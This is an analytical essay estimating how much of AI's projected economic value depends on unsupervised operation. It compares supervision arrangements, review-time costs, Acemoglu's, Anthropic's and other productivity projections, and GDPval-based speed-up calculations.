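# How Much of AI's Projected Economic Value Depends on Unsupervised Operation

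## What does it mean for AI to work unsupervised?

Large language models are programs that answer questions and write text or computer code on request. Developers now build them into AI agents, software that uses a model to work through many steps towards a goal, such as searching the web, running calculations and editing files. A firm can give an agent a task that would take a skilled employee a day and get a finished document back within an hour. Someone usually reads the document before anyone relies on it, and that person's time costs money. How much AI adds to the economy therefore depends partly on how much of this reading people do.

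For decades, engineers have used scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, traces these scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. Four arrangements are enough for a question about economic value, and they differ in how much human time goes into each finished result.

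### One market report, four arrangements

Suppose an analyst at a research firm has to write a report for a client on the market for home batteries. Without AI, she needs eight hours to collect sales figures and competitors' prices, build a forecast and write the report.

Under **assistance**, she still does the job herself. She asks a chatbot for likely data sources and has it summarise a long filing and draft the introduction. The work goes faster, but it is still limited by her own speed, and she has handled nearly everything that ends up on the page.

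Under **supervised delegation**, she types a request and AI does the whole job, from data collection to final draft, in a few minutes. She then spends two hours checking the figures against their sources, and the report goes to the client only after she approves it.

**Review by exception** makes sense once the firm has many reports to produce. The analyst reads one in ten, picked at random, or only those the software marks as doubtful, and the rest go to clients unread. If each report takes two hours to read, checking one in ten lets her cover forty reports a day instead of four. A random sample gives the firm an estimate of how often its drafts are wrong, but it doesn't help a client whose bad report fell outside the sample. Flags do help that client if the software can tell which of its drafts are bad.

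Economists have modelled the case in which workers flag the problems they cannot solve. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes firms in which an expert "solver" helps workers, human or AI, with those problems. If each request takes a fraction h of her time, and each worker can solve a fraction z of its problems unaided, she can support 1 / (h × (1 − z)) workers. If each request takes a quarter of her day and the AI needs help with one problem in ten, she can support forty. The model generously assumes that a worker who cannot solve a problem asks for help and otherwise produces nothing, so a wrong answer is never mistaken for a right one.

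Under **unsupervised operation**, the software emails the report to the client or feeds the forecast directly into the client's purchasing system without anyone reading it first. The firm may keep logs and hear about mistakes later. A client who spots a wrong figure the following week does not count as a check, because the error has already reached them.

Whether a firm's AI works unsupervised depends on what the checker actually does, and the job description can mislead. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief of company figures that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Both would call this supervised delegation, but the second brief goes out with both errors, much as it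 would have if nobody had opened it.

### Autonomous and unsupervised are different things

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can take in a job much like the market report, a request for help in understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy. The model, its tools and its working environment stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The operator and the collaborator do much of the work themselves, which is assistance or close to it. The consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. The agent contacts the approver only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off, which is close to review by exception. The observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

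An agent whose user only observes is as autonomous as an agent can be, but its work can still be supervised. Feng and colleagues describe the agent's run, and their example ends when the agent has polished its report. If the user then spends two hours checking that report before acting on it, this is supervised delegation, however many hours the agent worked alone. Conversely, a shop that publishes machine translations of its product pages as soon as they are generated is using AI without supervision, even though the translation program plans nothing and takes a single step.

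*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides a job into manual, augmented and automated steps. A person does a manual step. AI does an augmented step and a person verifies the output. AI does an automated step and nobody checks the output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps in one run, called a chain, and the data scientist verifies only the drafted report. The paper describes the earlier steps in such a chain as unsupervised work by AI, which is fair for those steps. But a person still checks the report before anyone uses it, so the chain as a whole is supervised delegation.

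A chain of AI steps can save a lot of time even when a worker checks the output. In one worked example, three steps take 35.4 units of worker time when each is assigned separately to the human or the AI, whichever requires less. Run as a single AI chain, they take 15.6, even though the chain fails about three times in four and the worker has to verify every attempt.

Ide and Talamàs use "autonomous" in another sense, for AI that can do production work as well as give advice. Their autonomous AI workers may still turn to human solvers. They find that output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises, but this does not show what happens when people stop checking the AI's work.

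### Task horizon and review time

A task horizon describes how large a job AI can manage. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements, as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. The agent is typically several times faster than the expert, and the horizon does not measure how long it can run alone. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and can be scored by a computer, so a horizon does not carry over directly to market reports. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that some work that is hard to check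 becomes worth automating only when the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Review time is the human time needed to decide whether a result can be used, not counting repairs. It depends on how much the checker wants to catch. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats checking as a separate cost that rises with depth, because a light check finds the obvious slips but a deeper one needs recomputation, outside sources or a specialist. Ten minutes with the battery report would expose a chart without labels, but the analyst would have to go back to the sales data to find a growth rate calculated from the wrong base year. Two hours of review is an assumption, though a plausible one. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, expert graders needed 109 minutes to assess work that took 404 minutes by hand.

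Horizons have lengthened quickly, but they don't show how review time changes, and researchers make opposite assumptions about it. Demirer and colleagues assume that verifying the last step of a chain takes the same effort however many steps came before. They admit this is a simplification, and argue that chains would still save time if each added step lengthened the check a little. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research to AI agents, argues that a checker must reconstruct the agent's chain of reasoning, so the effort grows with both the length and the depth of the work. On that view, the jobs most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Each assumption can be right for different kinds of work. A sixteen-hour programming job that ends in a reliable automatic test may take no longer to check than an eight-hour one, but a market forecast that rests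 on twice as many judgements probably takes longer to check.

### The supervised share

The supervised share is the value of AI when people check its results, divided by its value when they do not. For the battery report, AI saves the analyst nearly all eight hours if no one checks the result, and about six if checking takes two hours. The supervised share is therefore about 75%.

The smaller the share of AI's projected economic value that can be achieved under supervision, the more a firm or country gives up by declining unsupervised operation.

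The ratio is meaningful only if its numerator and denominator are for the same AI. If we compared today's chatbot, with a person at the keyboard, to a future agent that runs a department, most of the difference would come from the better model, not from the absence of supervision. The work other than checking also has to be the same in both cases. If the analyst needs half an hour to write a good request, she needs it with or without supervision, and the share becomes 5.5 over 7.5, or 73%.

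The supervised and unsupervised figures must also meet the same standard of quality, with any shortfall counted as a loss. Lijo does this by subtracting the expected time lost to the extra errors that get through from the time saved. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error, a two-hour check catches four of every five, and each error that escapes takes ten hours to fix. Unchecked reports then lose an hour each on average, and checked ones lose twelve minutes. Leaving aside the time the analyst spends on corrections, the supervised share rises from 75% to 83%. If an escaped error takes thirty hours to fix, the share is 108%, and the firm would be worse off without the check. Shares above 100% are ordinary wherever errors are expensive. The ratio is meaningless only when unchecked AI has no positive value, in which case adding a check gives up no value.

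### Two yardsticks

The 75% measures how much human time AI saves on a fixed amount of work. This first yardstick, **hours saved on fixed work**, suits a firm that has a set number of reports to deliver and wants to spend less on them.

The other measure is **growth in total output**, which gives a very different answer for the same report. An analyst who spends two hours checking each AI draft can release four reports in an eight-hour day, even if the AI drafts a hundred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in software, too, review capacity does not expand just because agents can produce more patches. Before AI, the analyst released one report a day, so supervised AI adds three. If all hundred drafts are sound and clients want them all, unsupervised AI adds ninety-nine, and the supervised share of the possible growth is about 3%.

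| Review time per report | Hours saved, out of eight | Supervised share by hours saved | Reports released per day | Supervised share by output, if AI can draft 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 2 hours | 6 | 75% | 4 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 88% | 8 | 7% |
| 30 minutes | 7.5 | 94% | 16 | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 7.9 | 99% | 96 | 96% |

Faster checking affects the time saved per report and the number of reports released differently. Cutting review from one hour to thirty minutes saves the analyst another half-hour per report, which hardly matters if the firm needs only one. It also doubles the number of reports she can release in the same review time.

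The 3% figure depends heavily on the assumption of a hundred reports a day. If clients want only six, unsupervised AI adds five and the supervised share by output rises to 60%. The hundredth report on home batteries is surely worth less than the first, so a fair measure of output has to count the value of the reports, not their number. Human time can also limit unsupervised work. If each request takes half an hour to write, one analyst can request sixteen reports a day without checking them, or about three with checking, which gives a share of roughly 15%. The firm could raise output by hiring more analysts, but an economy has only so many people who can judge a market forecast.

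Economists who study growth tend to start from that limit. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once AI makes execution cheap, human capacity to verify results becomes the binding constraint on growth. They track a "verifiable share", the part of AI's deployment that people can afford to verify, which differs from the supervised share. If AI drafts a hundred battery reports in a day and the analyst has time to check four, the verifiable share would be about 4%, while the supervised share by hours saved would stay at 75%.

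## What do the economic projections assume about human supervision?

Economists who project the gains from AI seldom state explicitly whether people will check its work. The assumption is usually implicit in their estimate of the saving per task. Estimates from studies that timed people until they finished a task account for any checking they did, while estimates based on time spent chatting with AI leave out most of it. Differences in the estimated saving per task explain most of the roughly sixteenfold gap between two of the best-known projections.

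### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024 by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, contains the best-known cautious estimate. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. Under this theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly the percentage fall in cost multiplied by the task's share of total output. If market reports made up 1% of the economy and AI halved their cost, productivity would rise by about 0.5%.

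The calculation needs four numbers:

1. Current AI could do or speed up about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Labour costs on these tasks fall by 27% on average.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers it to about 0.53%, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on tasks where the right answer depends on context and the result is hard to score, which are also the tasks that take longest to check.

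The 27% is the average of two studies of people using AI. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, professionals wrote documents such as press releases and short reports, and those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer-support staff whose software suggested replies resolved 14% more problems per hour. In both studies a person decided what to do with the AI's text, which is assistance, or at most supervised delegation of a very short job. The researchers measured finished work, so the 27% already accounts for the time people spent reading and correcting the text, but it doesn't show how carefully they read it.

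The 23% is instead the share of image-interpretation tasks, measured by pay, where replacing the worker with software would cost less than paying the worker. It comes from research on computer vision, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises. The researchers listed 414 tasks that such software could take over and asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be. They then compared the workers' pay with the cost of building a system that matched them. For example, a small bakery with five bakers spends about $14,000 a year on the time they take to inspect ingredients, far less than a suitable system would cost, but an industrial bakery might save money with one.

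So Acemoglu combines a saving measured while people were still doing the work with a share of tasks selected for automation. This probably makes his total too low as an estimate of what assistance can do, because a firm too small to justify its own inspection system can still pay for a chatbot subscription, which needs little customisation. Brookings also reports that the share would rise to as much as 88% if providers sold vision systems across whole industries at competitive prices. Replacing 23% with 88%, and changing nothing else, would raise Acemoglu's 0.66% to about 2.5%.

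Critics have objected more to what Acemoglu leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic effect but omits the channels that matter most. The complaint is fair if one reads 0.66% as a forecast of that whole effect. If the figure is read as a measure of what people save by using AI on existing tasks, its accuracy depends on the four numbers.

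### What a larger saving does to his total

In Acemoglu's formula, the total gain is proportional to the saving in labour costs on the affected tasks. If AI cut those costs by half, the ten-year gain would be about 1.2%. A cut of 75%, which the analyst with the battery report achieves when she spends two hours checking, would give 1.8%. If the tasks needed no human time at all, the cut would be 100% and the gain about 2.5%.

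Moving from the assistants of the early experiments to careful supervised delegation would therefore add about 1.2 percentage points to productivity growth over the decade, and removing the human check would add another 0.6. Even with no human involvement, productivity would grow only a quarter of a percentage point faster each year, because AI would still do only 4.6% of tasks. Rapid growth from AI would require it to reach a much larger share of the economy.

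That share may depend on supervision, which the calculation does not account for. Some tasks are so small or so frequent that a reviewer's time would cancel the saving, so firms would hand them to AI only if nobody had to check the results. Mistakes in other tasks would be so serious that firms would hand them over only if someone did.

### Anthropic's estimates from conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had the company's Claude model estimate how long each task would take a professional working alone and how long it took the person using AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80%. In the most extreme example, it estimated that teachers finished curriculum work in 11 minutes that would otherwise have taken four and a half hours.

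The researchers then weighted each saving by that task's share of the national wage bill, and assumed that tasks missing from the sample gained nothing. If all American workers came to use AI of that quality over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. Total factor productivity would grow about 1.1 points faster each year.

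The estimate counts the time people spend in the conversation but not what they do afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges includes checking the quality and accuracy of Claude's work. Anthropic also notes that randomised trials have generally found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. One possible reason is this unrecorded work, and another is that the trials used older models. Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates with tracked hours on 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own forecasts. This gives some reason to trust the 90-minute figure, but the test did not measure how long people spent checking.

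The effect of the missing time depends on how Anthropic measures the gain on each task, which is by the logarithm of the ratio between the time without AI and the time with it. Going from 18 minutes to 9 therefore counts as much as going from 90 to 45, so the last few minutes of human time strongly affect the estimated gain. The table below recalculates the 1.8 points for different amounts of human time. It makes the simplifying assumption that every task is like the average one, but it shows how sensitive the total is to human time.

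| Human time on a 90-minute task | Saving | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, to write the request | 94% | 3.2 points |
| 18 minutes, as in Anthropic's estimate | 80% | 1.8 points |
| 30 minutes (12 of them checking) | 67% | 1.2 points |
| 42 minutes (24 of them checking) | 53% | 0.9 points |
| 66 minutes, the saving Acemoglu uses | 27% | 0.3 points |

A 24-minute check is reasonable because it takes 27% of the original 90 minutes, the same proportion that the GDPval graders needed. Including it reduces the estimate by more than half.

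Acemoglu's multiplication measures hours saved on a fixed amount of work. Anthropic's logarithm is closer to measuring growth in total output, and is right if customers respond to cheaper reports by buying proportionately more of them. If the battery report takes six minutes to request and two hours to check, the gain with supervision is about 75% of the gain without it by Acemoglu's method and about 31% by Anthropic's.

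Differences between the two methods also explain most of the gap between the forecasts. Anthropic's estimate implies nearly 11% more total factor productivity over ten years, about sixteen times Acemoglu's 0.66%. The saving per task accounts for a factor of about six, because Anthropic's logarithm turns an 80% saving into 1.61, while Acemoglu uses 0.27. The remaining factor of nearly three comes mainly from Anthropic's larger set of tasks.

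### Adjusting for tasks that fail

In January 2026 Anthropic addressed the criticism that workers who have to check AI's output will gain less than the raw savings suggest. It estimated how often Claude succeeded at each kind of task and multiplied the savings by the success rate. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and to 1.0 for requests that businesses' own software sends to Claude automatically.

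Multiplying the gain by AI's success rate leaves out the time workers spend reading bad answers and confirming good ones. Anthropic defends the method by arguing that a task has many parts and workers may use AI only on the parts where it is effective. But workers often find out which parts those are by checking AI's work. Suppose AI fails one time in three on the average 90-minute task, and the worker spends 24 minutes checking every attempt and redoes the failures by hand. The gain then drops to about 0.4 points a year. The real reduction should be smaller, because she would presumably stop giving AI the tasks it fails most often.

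The same report also estimates the gain if the tasks in a job cannot easily replace one another, so that the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets done. Teachers, for example, can prepare lessons faster with AI and still spend just as long with their pupils. Under a fairly strong version of this assumption, the gain falls from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9, and adjusting for success as well leaves 0.8 for the app and 0.6 for business software. Under the opposite assumption, that workers can shift towards whatever AI does best, the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. Reviewing AI's work is a natural candidate for a limiting task, but Anthropic does not treat it as one because it works from a standard list of existing occupational tasks.

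The 1.8-point estimate is less firm than its reappearance in a second study suggests. The researchers had to decide how to handle tasks that appeared in only a few of the January sample's million conversations, and they chose the cut-off that reproduced their earlier result. Without a cut-off, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year, which they attribute to the much larger set of tasks included.

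Both estimates describe models from 2025, and newer ones may need less correction. The effects of AI use after a conversation ends are still poorly measured. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) states that the company had not been able to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and gives first results from a survey launched in April to learn more about them.

### A university projection and a bank's forecast

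*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a public policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applies Acemoglu's framework with different inputs. A job counts as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and the savings estimates come from recent studies of businesses that adopted the tools. The paper projects that generative AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035.

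Much like Acemoglu, the group uses a test of automation to decide which jobs AI affects, and studies of people working with AI to decide how much it saves. Where those studies measured what staff produced in their working hours, the savings estimate already accounts for the time staff spent checking AI's work.

Briggs and Kodnani, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published a much larger forecast in 2023. They estimated that AI would add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the ten years after it comes into wide use. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and classed about 7% of American jobs as ones that AI would replace and 63% as ones that it would complement. They also expected most displaced workers to find other work. Their calculation starts from what AI could do, not from how long people took when they used it,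 and it does not count review time separately. The forecast dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and economists still use it as a reference point. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the middle of its three scenarios.

### Scenarios in which AI does the work alone

That paper, Anthropic's newest projection (September 2026), includes the role of people as an explicit input. When AI augments a task, a worker still does it but at lower cost, whereas an automated task passes to capital, meaning the machines and software that firms own, and needs no labour. Supervised delegation is closer to augmentation, since a person still spends time on every result.

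The direct productivity gain depends on the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the fraction of the work in those tasks done with AI, and how much AI lowers the cost of that work. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, firms use it for 40% of the work in those tasks, and the cost of that work falls by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Multiplying 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of about 3%.

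| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all work done with AI | Fall in cost | Share of AI work with no worker | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 26% | 50% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 36% | 75% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 55% | 90% | +32% |

The productivity formula doesn't include the share of AI work done without a worker. A 36% cost cut raises productivity equally whether AI helps a person or replaces one, so supervision matters only if it changes the size of the cut. Korinek and colleagues estimate that cut more cautiously than Anthropic's earlier research did. They base today's savings on what trials and leading users have achieved after all costs, and even in their extreme scenario, costs fall by less than the 80% that Claude estimated for ordinary conversations. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from how much work AI takes on.

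GDP does depend on automation, because it also counts the output of additional machines. When AI takes over a task, firms invest in more computing capacity and the displaced workers eventually produce something else. The paper's simplified equations give a GDP gain of 8.6% for the middle scenario, close to the exact 8.3%. With the automated share set to zero and everything else unchanged, they give about 4.9%. So if a worker stayed in every task, a little over half of the GDP gain would remain, along with all of the direct productivity gain. If those workers actually checked the AI's output, the GDP gain would be smaller still, because checking would also reduce the saving on each task.

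The scenarios also include reviewing as new work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a nurse whose job comes to include checking how well AI sorts incoming patients and reviewing care plans it proposes. In the model, such new tasks keep some work with people, which reduces the GDP gain but leaves the productivity gain unchanged. The saving on each automated task accounts for the nurse's checking time only if the person choosing the inputs has already allowed for it.

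In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does, on its own, nearly all the knowledge work it is capable of, and it creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Even so, more than half of today's cognitive work would happen without AI in 2030. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and some of the economists who read an early draft thought the extreme one should be treated as a thought experiment.

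### The projections side by side

| Projection | Size | Horizon | Source of the saving per task | Checking time counted? | Arrangement assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity +0.66% in total | Ten years, to about 2034 | Two studies of people using AI at work | Yes, within measured working time | Assistance |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP +1.5% in total | 2035 | Studies of businesses that adopted AI tools | Yes, where the studies measured staff output | Mostly assistance |
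| Anthropic, November 2025 | Labour productivity growth +1.8 points a year | Ten years, to about 2035 | Claude's estimates from conversations | Only inside the conversation | Assistance and delegation, with later checks left out |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | +1.0 to +1.2 points a year; +0.6 to +0.8 with bottlenecks | Ten years, to about 2035 | The same estimates, multiplied by success rates | No; failures cost nothing to detect | The same, plus automated business use |
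| Goldman Sachs (a bank's forecast, 2023) | Labour productivity growth about +1.5 points a year | Ten years after wide adoption | How much of each job AI could do | Not separately | Mostly complemented jobs, some replaced |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP +1.6%, +8.3% or +32% in total | 2030 | Scenario assumptions, starting from trials and leading users | Not separately; only as part of the net saving | Half to nine-tenths of AI work needs no worker |

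Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton group assume supervised work, at least in their estimates of savings. The gains they project are small and don't require people to stop checking AI's work. A supervised economy could well exceed them, because AI has improved since the early experiments and fully delegating a task can save more than 27% even after a careful check.

Anthropic's two estimates from conversations leave out most of the checking. They match neither supervised nor unsupervised work exactly, because people read Claude's responses and redirected it during the conversations, but the researchers did not observe what anyone did with the result. The 1.8 points are too high as a forecast for supervised work with the models of that time. They would be a reasonable guess for unsupervised work only if the unchecked results were as good as a professional's, and the January success rates, about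 two in three for college-level tasks, rule that out.

Goldman Sachs assumes that AI replaces people in a minority of jobs. The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues assumes that people have no part in nine-tenths of the work AI does. Growth models in which machines eventually perform all labour project even larger gains. The highest forecasts also assume that AI reaches far more of the economy, so not all of their projected gains come from removing human supervision.

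## How much can AI save if a person checks every result?

If a person checks every result, the time she spends checking limits how much AI can save, however good the model becomes. A few measured times determine this limit, and OpenAI's GDPval test provides most of them for office work.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose a task takes a person H hours without AI. Under supervised delegation she spends P hours writing the request, waits L hours for the draft and checks it for V hours. If she finds faults, she also spends time repairing them. Her total is therefore at least P + L + V, and the speed-up, which is the old time divided by the new, cannot exceed

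H / (P + L + V).

Lijo proves this in one line and calls it a ceiling. The ceiling assumes that the draft needs no repairs, so a more accurate model cannot raise it. A faster model can raise it only by shortening the wait for the draft.

The battery report takes eight hours by hand. If the analyst spends half an hour on the request, waits five minutes and checks for two hours, AI can make her at most about 3.1 times as fast (480 minutes / 155 minutes). A flawless model that answered instantly would raise that limit to 3.2. For a much larger speedup, she would have to check faster or spend less time writing the request.

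The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Some steps of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors speed up only the rest. If those steps take 5% of the running time, extra processors can make the program at most 20 times faster. In delegated work, writing the request and checking the result are the steps that AI does not speed up.

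Checking an AI draft differs from the sequential steps in Amdahl's law because it is new work, which the analyst did not have when she wrote the report herself. Amdahl's sequential steps were part of the program from the start, so under his law extra processors never make the program slower. If checking takes longer than writing would have, the speedup ceiling falls below 1 and delegation loses time even with a perfect model.

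### GDPval's tasks and graders

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals averaging 14 years of experience and had them turn real work into 1,320 test tasks. The tasks come from 44 occupations whose U.S. workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the document or other file that a professional produced in response. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual for handling reservations from a list of steps and a set of screenshots.

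For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their rankings in writing. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which these experts preferred its work to the human professional's. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, had a win rate of 39%. This figure probably includes ties, because OpenAI later listed GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins or ties and 35.5% for clear wins. Including ties makes sense when judging whether a draft is usable, since a draft as good as the expert's would be.

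The time calculation uses three more numbers:

- The professionals' average of 404 minutes per task rests on their own estimates, which other members of their occupation checked.
- The graders' 109 minutes come from the researchers' monitoring software and stand in for review time.
- GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times as fast as the professionals, which works out at four and a half minutes each.

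OpenAI publicly made a comparison similar to the last one, describing the best models in its announcement, according to Lijo, as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". A firm would see a speed-up of that size only if it used every draft without reading it and every draft were good enough.

### Two ways of working with a checker

Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated what happens when an expert reads each draft. In the first procedure, "try once, then fix", she asks the model for one draft, reviews it and does the whole task herself if it falls short. With M for the model's time, R for review time and w for the win rate, the expected time is

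M + R + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speed-up is 404 / 360 = 1.12, and the expert saves 44 minutes, or 11% of her time.

In the second, "try n times, then fix", she asks for another draft whenever she rejects one, up to n drafts, and does the task herself only if all of them fail. She reads the second draft with probability 1 − w, the third with probability (1 − w)², and so on. Adding these up gives

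(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H.

Two tries take about 333 minutes with GPT-5. If she keeps trying until a draft satisfies her, the average time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. She reads between two and three drafts on average.

Both procedures save time only if the model's win rate is high enough. Getting and reading a draft takes 113.5 minutes and a good draft saves 404 minutes, so a model with a win rate below 28% wastes more time than it saves. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5% of comparisons, and using it this way would have slowed the expert by about an hour per task on average.

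The 1.39 figure is calculated as if every new draft had the same 39% chance of success. The researchers think this underrates the model, because the expert can improve her request after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing a task she knows. But tasks also differ in difficulty, and a failed draft suggests that the task is hard. If GPT-5 succeeded 60% of the time on half of the tasks and 18% of the time on the other half, its average would still be 39%, but an expert who kept trying until she got a good draft would need about 410 minutes per task, slightly more than without AI. In practice she would give up earlier on the hard tasks.

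The 1.12 figure has a similar weakness. It assumes that each task the model succeeded on would have taken 404 minutes by hand, the average for all tasks, although the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. If the tasks GPT-5 succeeded on took five hours by hand on average, its successes would save about 117 minutes per task attempted, barely more than the 113.5 minutes it takes to get and review a draft.

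### Between 1.12 and 3.56

An expert who finds a wrong total in a spreadsheet corrects it and keeps the rest. Lijo, an independent researcher whose preprint appeared in October 2026, therefore treats the work needed to fix a failed draft as unknown, anywhere from none to a complete redo. The ratio is the original 1.12 if every failed draft must be completely redone, and 404 / (4.5 + 109), or 3.56, if repairs take no work. The arithmetic agrees with GDPval's published numbers, and 3.56 is the ceiling applied to GDPval, which has no term for writing the request.

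The range reflects only uncertainty about repairs, with the 404 and 109 minutes held fixed. The true speed-up could therefore be below 1.12 if the successes are mostly short tasks, or above 3.56 if a real review is quicker than grading.

GDPval also has some evidence on where GPT-5 falls in the range. Patwardhan and colleagues showed a sample of its losing drafts to other experts, who rated about 29% of the drafts bad or catastrophic and preferred the AI's version in another 23% of cases. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the professional's work. If a reviewer rejected only the bad and catastrophic drafts, she would redo about 18% of tasks, and the average time would fall to 185 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.2 times and a saving of 54%. Part of this saving comes from accepting lower quality, since nearly three clients in ten would receive work that was usable but weaker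 than an expert's.

### Why the saving stops at 73%

The 109 minutes of review are 27% of the 404 minutes the expert would have spent. If a perfect model produced every draft instantly and she still checked each one, she would save the other 73%. Without the check she would save all 404 minutes, so the supervised share by hours saved is also 73%. Measured in money, the maximum saving is slightly higher, at 76%, because the researchers value the average task at $361 and its review at $86. A firm that wants more output instead of fewer hours could have each expert release at most 3.7 times as much work as before.

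Under the try-once formula, an expert who does other work while the model drafts saves a share of her time equal to the win rate minus 27 percentage points. The most she can save is 73%, when the model wins every comparison.

Win rates have risen quickly since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gives 70.9% wins or ties for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% in the April comparison. The table applies the try-once formula to these scores and keeps the 404 and 109 minutes unchanged.

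| Model | Wins or ties against experts | Minutes of review per task | Average minutes redoing failures | Expert time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 109 | 246 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | 70.9% | 109 | 118 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 109 | 61 | 58% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 109 | 0 | 73% |

With GPT-5, the expert lost more than twice as much time to failed drafts as to review, but with GPT-5.5 she spends more time on review than she loses to failed drafts. Better drafts could save her at most another 15% of the original hours, while dropping the review would save 27%, before counting any losses from errors. So as models improve, more of the remaining gain depends on checking less.

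OpenAI reported these scores for its own models, and they don't measure how long the newer drafts take to review. An expert may read a clean draft faster than a messy one, but may need longer to find a mistake in work that looks professional throughout.

The newer models may also be slower. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, which could mean a wait of up to 37 minutes per task. An expert who sat idle for that long would save 35% of her time instead of 44%.

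OpenAI's next major releases did not extend the series. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement, gives results only for GDPval-AA, a version of the test adapted by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. These results are Elo scores, which rank competitors by their results against each other and give no win rate against human experts. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the company had left GDPval out of its launch materials. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version and placed Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the July models, so a newer model does not necessarily do better at this kind of work.

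### How firm is the 73%?

The 109 minutes come from grading, which differs from a working review. Graders were new to the task, had to read at least two deliverables and had to justify their ranking in writing. The analyst who ordered the battery report knows what she asked for and has one report to read, so she might need less time. But a grader only had to decide which version was better. Someone approving a forecast that a client will spend money on may have to trace its figures back to the sources, and could easily need more than 109 minutes.

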